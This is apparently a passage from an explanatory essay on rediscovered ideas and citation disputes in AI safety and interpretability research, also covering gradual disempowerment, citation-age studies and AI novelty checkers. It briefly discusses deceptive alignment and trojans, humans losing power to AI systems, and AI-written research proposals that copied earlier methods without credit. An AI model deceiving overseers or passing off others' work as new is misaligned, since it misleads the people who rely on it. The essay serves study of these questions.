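Their case depends heavily on how much people's leverage comes from being useful. States spend large sums on pensioners, who do little paid work but do vote. If votes can protect pensioners, they might protect everyone. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and who could strike in the meantime. Nobody knows how much votes would count if no voter had that kind of leverage.

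### What the AI versions add

Winner listed five ways in which the people who run large systems shape their surroundings to suit the system. Four of them have a counterpart in the recent AI work:

| Winner's pattern | His example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Control of markets | Companies buy up their suppliers or fix prices in long contracts | Automated companies trade mainly with one another |
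| Control of politics | Regulated industries dominate their regulators | AI companies push against regulation to protect future profits |
| Search for a new mission | NASA looks for projects after the Moon landings | No close counterpart |
| Creation of needs | Power companies advertise luxury electrical appliances | Some people promote romantic relationships with AI out of self-interest |
| Use of a crisis to justify growth | Two rival defence departments each cite the other's weapons | States race to develop AI for strategic advantage |

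The main difference is that Winner's systems depend on the public, while the companies in Critch's production web can be one another's customers. Advertisers worked hard to create demand because factories could not run without customers, and Winner described a population that advertising kept busy with its "necessary tasks of consumption". Similarly, Butler's machines depended on mechanics, Ellul's technique had to satisfy social needs, and Mumford's megamachine consisted of people.

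This also affects how people can resist. Winner traced his interest in the subject to a speech at Berkeley in December 1964, in which a student leader urged listeners to put their bodies on the gears and stop the machine. That tactic works only if the machine needs people to run it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that strikes, protests and soldiers' refusals would all lose force if AI systems did the work and the policing. They compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, although farmers depend on their cattle.

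Some of Winner's argument is missing from the newer version. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as how well a system satisfies what people want. But if reverse adaptation changes what people want to match what AI systems provide, those systems will appear well aligned by this definition. Kulveit and colleagues recognize that culture shapes preferences, and answer that one can still study how different cultures affect people's welfare. That shifts the standard from what people want to what is good for them, which is much harder to measure and more open to dispute.

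The remedies differ too. In a chapter on Frankenstein, Winner proposed that people disconnect from a technology for a time to find out how they depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taking measurements, such as AI's share of output, as well as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight. They expect such limits to be temporary, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit they lose by following it, and countries without the rule would gain an advantage. They also say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

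### Technological determinism and who decides

Critics of *technological determinism*, the view that technology itself drives social change, object that it hides the people who make the decisions. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this case with the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men enjoyed the high-wheeled bicycles of the 1870s for their speed and danger, while many women and older men considered them unsafe. The low-wheeled design replaced them because manufacturers, cyclists and other groups gradually settled on what a bicycle was for, not because it was an inevitable technical improvement.

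This objection is also political. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars widely recognize an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, because people who think a technology is unavoidable have no reason to vote or campaign about it. Winner had tried to guard against this with his image of the driver, and he later presented his theory as a complement to accounts of how society shapes technology. In 1993 he replied to Pinch, Bijker and their followers that a history of the groups that shaped a technology leaves out everyone who had no say in it.

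In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a way to combine the two views. He argued that economic and military competition limits what can happen on a large scale, even if each group can make uncompetitive choices for a while. Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades the country had built a modern army and industry. Choosing a worse bicycle carried no military risk, so cyclists had much more freedom. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe granted that technology only opens a door, but argued that "military economic competition" is what "forces us through".

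Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's paper and rely on a similar mechanism. They also quote a 2024 study of states by MacInnes and others, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Competition can explain why a manager or minister who sees the danger might still go ahead. The AI versions of the critique therefore do not depend on technology having a will or momentum of its own, which answers part of Pinch and Bijker's objection.

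The objection still applies in two ways. First, competition is partly the result of decisions, since governments can sign treaties and companies can agree to common limits. Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause when it lacks a clear lead over its rivals is evidence of competitive pressure, but identifiable people made that decision. Second, belief in competition can strengthen it. A company that is sure its rivals will build a dangerous system has a reason to build it first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences, whether or not determinism is true. Dafoe answers that people who want to influence history need a realistic idea of what they can change, so that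 they can put their effort where it will last.

The other difficulty is that the AI versions often treat "humans" as one group. If wages collapse, the owners of AI companies will gain long before people as a whole lose control. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that most of the debate concerns power concentrating among a few people, but they think AI systems could also displace the owners. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, who lost influence to industrialists. But the industrialists were also people, so the example shows only that power can move from one human group to another.

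*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes a different assumption, that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. Both Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and that of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who described AI risks accumulating until some event triggers a collapse, depend on it. This matters because, in the simple model of wages, workers would earn about three times as much as they did at the start if automation stopped halfway. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every role, though it doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

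Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Butler, Ellul, Mumford or Winner. They draw mainly on economics, political science, research on cultural evolution and earlier writing about AI, and they credit Christiano, Critch, Hendrycks and Kasirzadeh. The overlap with Winner looks like rediscovery, although some of them may have read him without citing him. Dafoe's paper, which they cite, was part of a debate that Ellul and Winner had helped to start, so anyone who followed that reference could have found both the older argument and the objections to it.

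## Disputes over credit and citation

In 2023, several language researchers said publicly that the mechanistic interpretability community, which had taken up the study of language models, was presenting old methods and findings as new. Butler, Ellul and Mumford could not object to missing citations in AI research on gradual disempowerment, because they died decades before it began.

### Two communities studying the same models

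By 2016, language researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, added an interpretability track to its conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from this community, describe how a second interpretability community formed alongside it.

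Chris Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020, while studying image classifiers at OpenAI. Most interpretability research on images then relied on saliency maps, which many of his former colleagues at Google Brain distrusted. One senior colleague had told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people that he was doing something different, namely working out the algorithms in a network's weights.

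The name marked a real difference in computer vision. In 2021 Olah and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Language researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps from computer vision and had mostly studied attention, individual units and the geometry of activations, as the new community would.

Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing because a better understanding of models might help companies build more dangerous ones. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and the newcomers may have assumed that those researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested.

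It soon became hard to say what made research "mechanistic". Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the new community, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. In 2024, the language researcher Jacob Andreas suspected that the distinction lay mainly in "the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree, since one of the four meanings they list for the term is research by members of that community.

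### Complaints of reinvention

Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called Zou and colleagues' paper on steering important but complained in the same post that it neglected earlier work. Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many of the claims in another piece of work were already in print, and that the omission was "not atypical". Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

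Remarks like these are hard to check, but one of Saphra and Wiegreffe's own examples, *activation patching*, is specific. Activation patching is a way to find which part of a model carries a piece of information. For example, a researcher records a model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the activations at one layer replaced by the recorded ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that layer carries information about the location.

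Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and others, but teams led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Vig's team, which included Belinkov, used it to study gender bias in language models. Nanda also classified activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but did not classify Meng's paper that way, although Meng had used the technique to edit what a model knows.

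One wrong attribution in a guide is a small mistake, but newcomers learn the field's history from these guides. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular introductions often start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so their readers would have no reason to look for a paper from 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's account is limited as evidence because they belong to one side of the dispute and rely heavily on social media posts by people who were annoyed at the time. These posts show that the grievance was real and fairly widespread, but not how often interpretability papers omitted relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe did discuss their paper with Olah, Nanda and Belinkov before publishing it.

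### Casper's list and the replies

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, had made a longer version of the complaint on the alignment community's own forum in February 2023. He wrote that he had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects rather than focus much on reading the literature. He had also helped write a survey of interpretability with 21 subsections. Only one was about circuits, the groups of connected units that mechanistic interpretability mostly studied, and only four drew substantially on work by AI safety researchers.

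He gave several examples of work that he thought safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed:

| Work in AI safety | Older counterpart, according to Casper |
|---|---|
| Working out the algorithm that a network implements | Program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to match a description or examples |
| Superposition, and units that respond to unrelated things | Entanglement |
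| Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing another aim | Trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data |
| Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's beliefs by comparing a statement with its negation | Probing that generates its own training signal from paired examples |
| Softmax linear units, which make the units in a layer compete to be active | Lateral inhibition, a form of which image classifiers used in 2012 |

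The replies were divided. One reader had seen the same neglect of outside work in research on inverse reinforcement learning. Another thought that interpretability researchers might learn from program synthesis, but that "reinventing" was far too strong a word. A third objected to comparing deception with trojans, because a trojan makes a model behave very differently when a particular cue appears, whereas deception depends on the model's reasoning and may not change its behaviour so sharply. A fourth downvoted the post, arguing that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable and that Casper had not answered the best case for doing so.

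A commenter wrote that it is not necessarily bad for two groups to work on one idea under different names, and that academics always grumble about being left out of somebody's references. Casper answered that the two vocabularies had confused him personally, and that he cared less about the missing citations than about the separate line of research that followed. The commenter replied that groups in research normally use different words for the same topic. The commenter agreed that it is a problem if a group wastes effort because it has cut itself off, but said critics have to demonstrate this by naming work that someone claimed as new and the earlier work that already contained it.

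The commenter's standard is a good one, and Casper's examples meet it to different degrees. Program synthesis is the weakest, because it shows that explaining a network may be as hard as writing a program automatically, but two problems can be equally hard without being the same. The activation function and the probe are stronger because a reader can compare the methods directly. Casper conceded that many safety researchers already understood the connection with trojans.

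Casper's own history also shows how easy it is to miss a predecessor. He wrote that, to his knowledge, a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues was the first in deep learning to use "superposition" for how a network represents concepts. He limited the claim to deep learning, but Smolensky had formally defined the word for neural representations in 1990.

Casper was milder in a podcast interview that May with Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher he had worked with as an intern. He said the community was young and small and sometimes too eager to rename and "rehash" existing work. When Filan pointed out that one of the early papers on superposition had discussed entanglement, Casper agreed that the citations existed. He also acknowledged that having two vocabularies can help people understand a subject. Turing machines and the lambda calculus are different descriptions of computation that turned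 out to be equivalent, and computer scientists arguably learned more from having both.

### Counting papers, co-authors and citations

Quotations and forum threads cannot show how far apart two communities are. Several researchers have tried to measure this, but none counted citations between language researchers and the mechanistic interpretability community.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the peer-reviewed literature. Their search of two scholarly databases, which closed on November 1, 2023, found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added another 117. They kept 383 after screening. They did not search LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, although they described the two as central to discussion in certain communities. They recommended that later reviews include both forums.

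The review's choice of where to search affects what the field looks like. Of the eight types of risk it counted, the rarest was "undesirable behavior", which includes wireheading, programs that modify themselves and existential risk. Much of the writing about these subjects was on sites outside the search, so a reader might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone studies them. The review does not measure who cites whom, but it shows how a careful search of academic databases can miss most of one community's work.

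Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used lists of typical terms and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field.

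They also found that a chain of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" to the same people at random, the figure was 21.5%. The communities are therefore further apart than chance would produce, but not enormously.

Both results probably overstate the separation. Researchers got their labels from the same papers that linked them to their co-authors, so writing a safety paper together moved both people's labels toward safety. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) had used terms from both lists, compared with only 9.5% of the papers. Many people seem to work on both subjects but write about them in separate papers.

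Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the connection between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was 86.4% when field labels were assigned at random, so nearly all of this concentration is typical of co-authorship networks, in which a few prolific researchers connect everyone else.

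Co-authorship is also a poor measure of credit, since people can cite researchers they have never met. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) counted citations between research on reward models, which score text to train a language model, and research on evaluation metrics, which score text to judge one. He took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 citations per field per year, and searched the titles and abstracts of the cited papers for words such as "metric" and "reward".

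Fewer than 10% of the citations in papers on reward models and metrics went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of those in reward-model papers went to other work on rewards. The gap persisted throughout the period. However, only 15–20% of the citations in metric papers went to other work on metrics, which makes the low rate between the fields less striking. Nobody knows how often the two fields should cite each other, and a keyword search will misclassify some papers.

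Gehrmann's history is more persuasive than the percentages. By 2016, language researchers were using metrics as rewards and had found that models learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. Training on human preferences came from research on games and robots in 2017. In 2020 a team at OpenAI applied it to writing summaries but, as Gehrmann points out, did not use the collections of human judgments or the newer metrics that language researchers had already built. Gehrmann has an interest in the matter too, since he works on metrics and was on Vig's 2020 team.

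### Ideas from forum posts

Alignment researchers also complain that academics may use ideas from forum posts without credit. Forum members have warned one another that someone could add a little to an idea from a post and claim credit for all of it, because academics may not count the post as prior work.

An academic could fail to cite a forum post without being dishonest. The databases that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched do not cover forums, so someone looking for related work in the usual way will not find a post. Someone who does find one may prefer to cite a paper, because reviewers are more likely to trust it. An idea may also emerge over several posts and dozens of comments, with no obvious source to cite.

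The simplest solution is for forum authors to turn their posts into papers, but that takes time. One author logged 89 hours on a conversion and guessed that the total was closer to 150. The author thought that the additional writing, diagrams and citations improved the work, but that adjusting page margins did not. Some authors also complained that preprint servers had rejected their work without explanation.

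Others doubt that the effort is always worthwhile. In a reply to the LessWrong post *Publish or perish*, one researcher argued that it takes more time away from research on some projects than on others. The researcher also disputed the idea that academics do not read blog posts, pointing out that many peer-reviewed machine learning papers have accompanying posts.

Academics do cite some forum posts. Langosco and colleagues credited the posts behind their experiments, and Li and colleagues cited Turner's post on steering. The *logit lens* is a method for reading a model's provisional guess at the next word from its intermediate layers. It first appeared in a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite alongside academic papers. These posts all proposed something other researchers could use, and it may be harder to get credit for a general argument.

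Fewer documented cases support the complaint about forum posts than the complaint about reinvention. The three counting studies cannot settle whether the forum complaint is justified, because they relied on conference proceedings and indexes of scholarly papers. To test it, someone would have to compare the dates and contents of forum posts with those of later papers.

### Explaining the missing citations

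Some of the omissions were due to ignorance. Many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside machine learning, often because they were worried about existential risk, and learned the subject from guides that began in 2021. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for omissions by the field's leaders. Olah and his colleagues knew about research on entanglement, since they referred to it briefly in 2020, and Casper acknowledged that the team's 2022 paper on superposition discussed it much more thoroughly.

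Where the two groups published probably mattered more, because it affected what each could know. A conference paper has to include a section on related work, and specialist reviewers may notice what is missing. A forum post needs neither a related work section nor review, although knowledgeable readers may comment on it. When mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to conferences in 2023, they mostly chose general machine learning conferences over the specialist language tracks, whose reviewers would have been more likely to recognize a method from 2020.

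The ACL language conferences had limited authors' freedom to post drafts publicly while seeking publication, which discouraged a community used to sharing results immediately. Michael Saxon, one of the critics, blamed people who did not engage with ACL papers, but in the same post he complained that such rules put young language researchers at a disadvantage when publicizing their work.

Money and prestige help explain why the dispute became bitter. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars to mechanistic interpretability. In 2024 Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people about to start doctorates which subject excited them most, and they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Language researchers had reason to resent a new name that brought attention to work like theirs,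 but also reason to adopt it, and many did. This does not show that anyone left out citations to gain an advantage. Olah said the name was meant to escape the bad reputation of older methods.

The two interpretability communities also had somewhat different aims. Language researchers were more interested in linguistics, and many of the newcomers wanted to prevent a catastrophe. But activation patching can serve either purpose, so these aims do not explain why anyone would overlook who had used it first.

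Disagreements about aims matter more between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe an argument, common among ethics researchers, that concern about future catastrophes takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Safety researchers sometimes reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to apply. Better search tools would not resolve either objection. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) adds that researchers use "alignment" for several concepts, and recommends that they specify which system they are aligning and how they measure success.

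### Repairs since 2024

ACL has dropped its rule on drafts, which had discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers. In 2024, Geiger, Nanda and the language researcher Mor Geva were among the organizers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that long-established language researchers often speak at the newer community's meetings. In 2023, Belinkov publicly invited members of that community to submit to language conferences, and Nanda conceded on a panel at BlackboxNLP that they rarely did.

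Proposals for further improvement differ. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with mixed panels of reviewers. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* recommends separate tracks for different kinds of alignment research, with suitable reviewers for each, though cautiously, because the current categories may not be the right ones. Separate panels would be better at noticing that an author had missed earlier work in the same specialty, but mixed panels would have a better chance of noticing that another field had already done the work, which was the usual complaint in the interpretability dispute.

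Introductions to the subject have begun to cover older work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of recent methods, considers work from 2018 onwards, with an emphasis on 2025 and 2026. The 2020 papers by Vig's and Geiger's teams fall within that period, but Mikolov's word analogies and the first studies of grammar in neural networks came earlier.

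## Institutional memory and the cost of repeated work

A newcomer who learns interpretability from a review of work since 2018 may never come across Tal Linzen's 2016 criticism of word analogies, and may repeat the mistakes he found. Cases in which AI safety researchers overlooked earlier work are easy to find, but it is much harder to show how much time they lose as a result, or that they would do better by reading more.

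### How ideas drop out of use

Much early alignment writing appeared on websites that depended on a few people. By 2015, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, Arbital team members alexei and Eric B (2016) agreed with a recent post that this decline had fragmented important conversations, and offered Arbital as the new meeting place. Arbital's developers gave up the project the following year. LessWrong relaunched in late 2017 with new software and a full-time team.

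Arbital held a large part of the field's theory, including about a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky. In its last years, nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how the LessWrong team and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved the public pages to LessWrong by early 2025. A mirror site had kept copies readable, so the text was never entirely lost. But according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, most of it had not found the readers it deserved. The pages had no set reading order, so the LessWrong team chose about twenty, arranged them and paid test readers to comment on the choice.

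Distill, an online journal known for interactive articles on machine learning, stopped accepting new work in 2021. Its volunteer editors sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single article, and several of them burned out. They also decided that most authors would do better to publish their own work. Existing articles stayed online, but new authors could no longer get that editing. The editors' statement, which Chris Olah helped to draft, lists as one benefit of journal review that it can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. Language researchers later complained that mechanistic interpretability lacked this kind of engagement.

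Criticism made inside a company may never reach anyone else. In 2023 OpenAI published research on *weak-to-strong generalization*, which tests whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The LessWrong post *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* is by someone who criticized this work inside OpenAI and regrets not doing so publicly. A commenter who had also expected the approach to fail says it did not work out. Outsiders, including those with the same doubts, could not read the internal criticism or respond to it. Safety engineers publish accident reports to help others avoid the same accident, but there is no such custom for research ideas that insiders considered unpromising.

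New terms also make older work harder to find. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a systematic review, describes a literature that consists mostly of techniques and proposals for how to think about the problem, with new research agendas in most years. Some new terms point to their sources. Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's Curse" contains one older name, and its Arbital page explains that the term combines two. His "context disaster" has no such clue, so the announcement of the Arbital import explains that people would now call it "misgeneralization".

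Growth makes the problem worse. By one rough count, the technical AI safety workforce has grown by about a fifth every year since 2010. At that rate, a field doubles in about four years, so at least half its members are always recent arrivals. Many newcomers learn from guides that go back only a few years, and Casper had often heard people advise them to start projects rather than read much.

### What researchers have measured

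If forgetting earlier work wasted a lot of effort, teams would often repeat experiments that had already failed elsewhere, or raise objections that others had already answered. Ideas would also go unused for a long time after they were first stated. Something like each of these has happened. Researchers extended self-consistency with filters that minimum Bayes risk decoding already had. Linzen called for simple baselines nine years before AxBench applied that demand to steering. People were discussing goal misgeneralization on forums by 2016, and the CoinRun experiment followed in 2021.

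Not all of that delay was waste, since the CoinRun experiment needed agents that could play well while pursuing the wrong goal. Nobody appears to have counted such cases across AI safety, so it is unclear how typical they are. Failed experiments would be the hardest to count because researchers seldom publish them.

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) analysed about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the works they cited had appeared in the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) found a similar pattern across AI. The average reference was more than 12 years old in 2013 and less than 7 years old in 2022.

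Nguyen and Eger attribute the change to how quickly these fields produce new work, not to a bias against old work. If a field's output grows by a fifth every year, about 60% of all its papers are less than five years old, so references picked at random would also be mostly recent.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, think that growth is not the main cause. In language processing, the share of citations that went to work more than ten years old fell by 12.8% from its 2015 peak, and in machine learning it fell by 5.5%. To allow for growth, they divided the average age of a field's references by the logarithm of the number of papers, V:

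adjusted age = average age / log(V + 1)

For language processing, the adjusted figure still fell by 10.4%. But this formula does not remove the effect of growth. Suppose authors always cite work that is 12 years old on average, and the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000. The adjusted age falls by a quarter, although citation habits have not changed. The 10.4% fall therefore does not rule out Nguyen and Eger's explanation.

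Even if the fall had nothing to do with growth, the fall would not show that forgetting old work is harmful. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge how much relevant old work goes uncited, and that forgetting some of it makes room for new ideas.

### When a search pays

A researcher can still estimate whether looking for earlier work is worthwhile. Suppose a literature search takes 3 researcher-days and redoing the work takes 60. If p is the probability that the search finds the answer, searching first takes an average of

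3 + 60(1 − p)

days. Going straight to work takes 60. Searching is therefore better when 60p is greater than 3, which means when p is above 5%. With a 20% chance of success, it saves 9 days on average.

The threshold is low, but p is the chance that the earlier work exists multiplied by the chance that a search would find it if it does. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody has already solved the problem, but only a 15% chance of finding the solution because it uses different terms. Then p is 4.5%, and a sensible researcher skips the search. If a glossary or a well-read colleague raised the chance of finding it to 50%, p would be 15% and a search would save 6 days on average. Renaming can therefore make it reasonable for each researcher not to look for work that would help them.

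The calculation also covers only one team. If five teams are about to start the same project and the first shares what it finds, a successful search saves 300 days, so searching saves time on average when p is above 1%. A team that considers only its own time will search too little.

However, people often understand an idea better after working it out themselves. If that understanding is worth 20 of the 60 days, finding the answer saves only 40, and the threshold rises to 7.5%. The old answer may also be wrong, or fit a slightly different question, so somebody has to check it. And if everyone starts by reading the same texts, they are more likely to make the same mistakes. The rule also leaves out some benefits of searching, since a search that does not find the answer may still turn up a useful method or a serious objection.

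### The argument against early translation

Wahle and colleagues warn that too much forgetting leads researchers to reinvent concepts and methods needlessly, and they want authors to engage more with older work and other fields. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, by contrast, argues that alignment researchers paid too much attention to mainstream machine learning. An *ontology* here means the basic concepts people use to describe a subject.

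The post argues that the concepts of machine learning researchers and alignment researchers did not fit together. In machine learning, designers were supposed to set an agent's goals through a reward function, so even the idea of instructing an AI system in ordinary language was hard to express. The field also had no place for *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Language models later made both ideas hard to avoid. The post concludes that alignment researchers had the better concepts and wasted time defending them against objections that seemed trivial to them.

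Translating an idea into machine learning terms could also damage it. The post's main example is "goal misgeneralization", which implies that there is a correct way to generalize from the training data. Nothing in CoinRun's training levels made one goal correct. The author thinks this kind of ambiguity is the real problem and that the term obscures it. In the author's view, new ideas need protection from machine learning until they are strong enough to replace the existing concepts.

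The criticism of the term is fair, since the coin was the right goal only because the designers intended it to be. But by putting the idea into machine learning terms, Langosco and colleagues also produced a formal definition, an experiment and a partial remedy. The post doesn't weigh these gains against the confusion, although it says that Owain Evans and others may have done interesting experiments because they put another idea, "out-of-context reasoning", into machine learning terms.

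Isolation from outside critics also has risks. The post praises a newer idea, the study of models in terms of personas. One commenter calls this research unfalsifiable and doubts that it has produced anything of value, while another thinks it has helped guide experiments on how fine-tuning changes a model's general behaviour. Outside critics can help settle such disagreements by asking what a concept predicts. The post concedes that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and "more grounded in the existing literature".

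The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The post objects to recasting ideas in the terms of current machine learning. That is no reason to avoid reading Holmstrom and Milgrom or the system safety literature. Researchers can keep their own term for a new idea and still name the most similar older ones, as Yudkowsky did with Goodhart's Curse. Otherwise, the idea is harder for others to find.

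### Surveys and wikis

One person's survey can save many others a search. *AI Alignment* (2023) covers learning from feedback, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and safety evaluations, among other subjects, in more than 50 pages. But a survey ages quickly in a field whose vocabulary keeps changing. A *living review*, which is meant to be revised regularly, avoids this only if someone keeps updating it.

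The alignment community's closest equivalents to living reviews are its wikis, which have struggled to find contributors. A commenter on *wiki.lesswrong.com is live*, the announcement of an early LessWrong wiki, suggested that many people would do more good working on the wiki than writing posts and comments, and asked how to reward that work. LessWrong later let readers vote on individual edits to encourage good ones, but this did not quite work. Another obstacle, raised in discussion of the Arbital import, is that people who could write a much better page often don't try because they expect whoever wrote the existing one to undo their changes. To address this, LessWrong adopted Arbital's approach of letting them add their own version as a separate tab, or "lens", and sorting the versions by readers' votes.

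A wiki can also lead readers from an old question to later work on it. In a comment on the Arbital page about Goodhart's Curse, a collaborator of Drake Thomas reports progress on the conditions that Yudkowsky had left open and links to the work.

### AI tools for finding earlier work

AI tools could make searches easier and find work that uses different terms, but they can also repeat earlier work without credit. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for uncredited sources in 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts judged that 36% of the documents copied a method outright or took much of it from two or three papers. The earlier papers' authors confirmed this for 24% of the documents. One proposal described a published technique but called its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Experts in a previous study had missed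 the match, but they were judging the proposal's novelty, not looking for a source.

The instruction to presume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious, and in four cases the original authors lowered the scores substantially. The documents also came from models that are now old. But Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated detection on 480 published papers that GPT-4o had disguised as new proposals. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a proposal together with its source, each recognized the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source themselves through an academic search engine, the rates fell to 69% and 51%. OpenScholar, a research search tool, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals tried on them.

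Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven novelty checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. Most of the checks came from systems that generate research ideas, and a newer model served as the judge. They rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 proposals and gave each check a list of up to 20 papers that either included or left out the original paper. They also used 400 AI-generated proposals whose ideas researchers later published. A good check should accept these proposals.

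| Check | Disguised papers rejected, original on the list | Disguised papers rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si et al. | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov (the team's own) | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

The first check in the table caught every copy only because it rejected nearly everything. ClaimNov compares a proposal's individual claims with those in earlier papers. It did best overall, but its lead over CoI-Agent could be due to chance once the team accounted for proposals that shared a source.

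Identifying the earlier work that deserved credit was harder. The team took 160 papers for which a conference reviewer had said that an earlier work already contained one of the contributions, and placed that work among 19 others. ClaimNov ranked it first 21% of the time, compared with 37% for a simple search for the most similar paper. Because every list was short and fixed, the study provides little evidence about finding a paper among millions, which Gupta and Pruthi had identified as the weak point. An earlier benchmark by two of the same researchers, *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026), had found no automatic measure of novelty that was satisfactory in every respect.

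Language models generally cannot trace what they write back to the documents it came from. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) therefore argues that much of the recent literature probably contains uncredited copying. The paper infers this from how widely researchers use the models, not from a count of cases.

Some developers now build memory into the research process. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four "librarian" agents first compile a survey of earlier methods. Five other agents then read it and work in parallel on the same alignment failure, posting their results to a shared forum. Each agent starts every attempt in a fresh session and relies on a file that lists its earlier attempts and their scores, so unsuccessful attempts leave a record, unlike the criticism of weak-to-strong generalization inside OpenAI. However, the survey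 can include only the work that the librarians find.

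## Whether independent rediscovery shows that a problem is real

Automated researchers that all start from one survey may all repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Agreement among people who have never read one another is stronger evidence. If an economist, a biologist and a robotics engineer with different aims and methods all run into the same problem, it is probably real and not a product of one community's assumptions. Many of the problems that worry alignment researchers have earlier versions in other fields, but how far this supports their concerns depends on how independent those versions are.

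### The study of multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a summary of their paper, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, called such cases *multiples* and argued that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. In one of his examples, repeated in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, other scientists made many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries again because the originals had remained unknown after his death.

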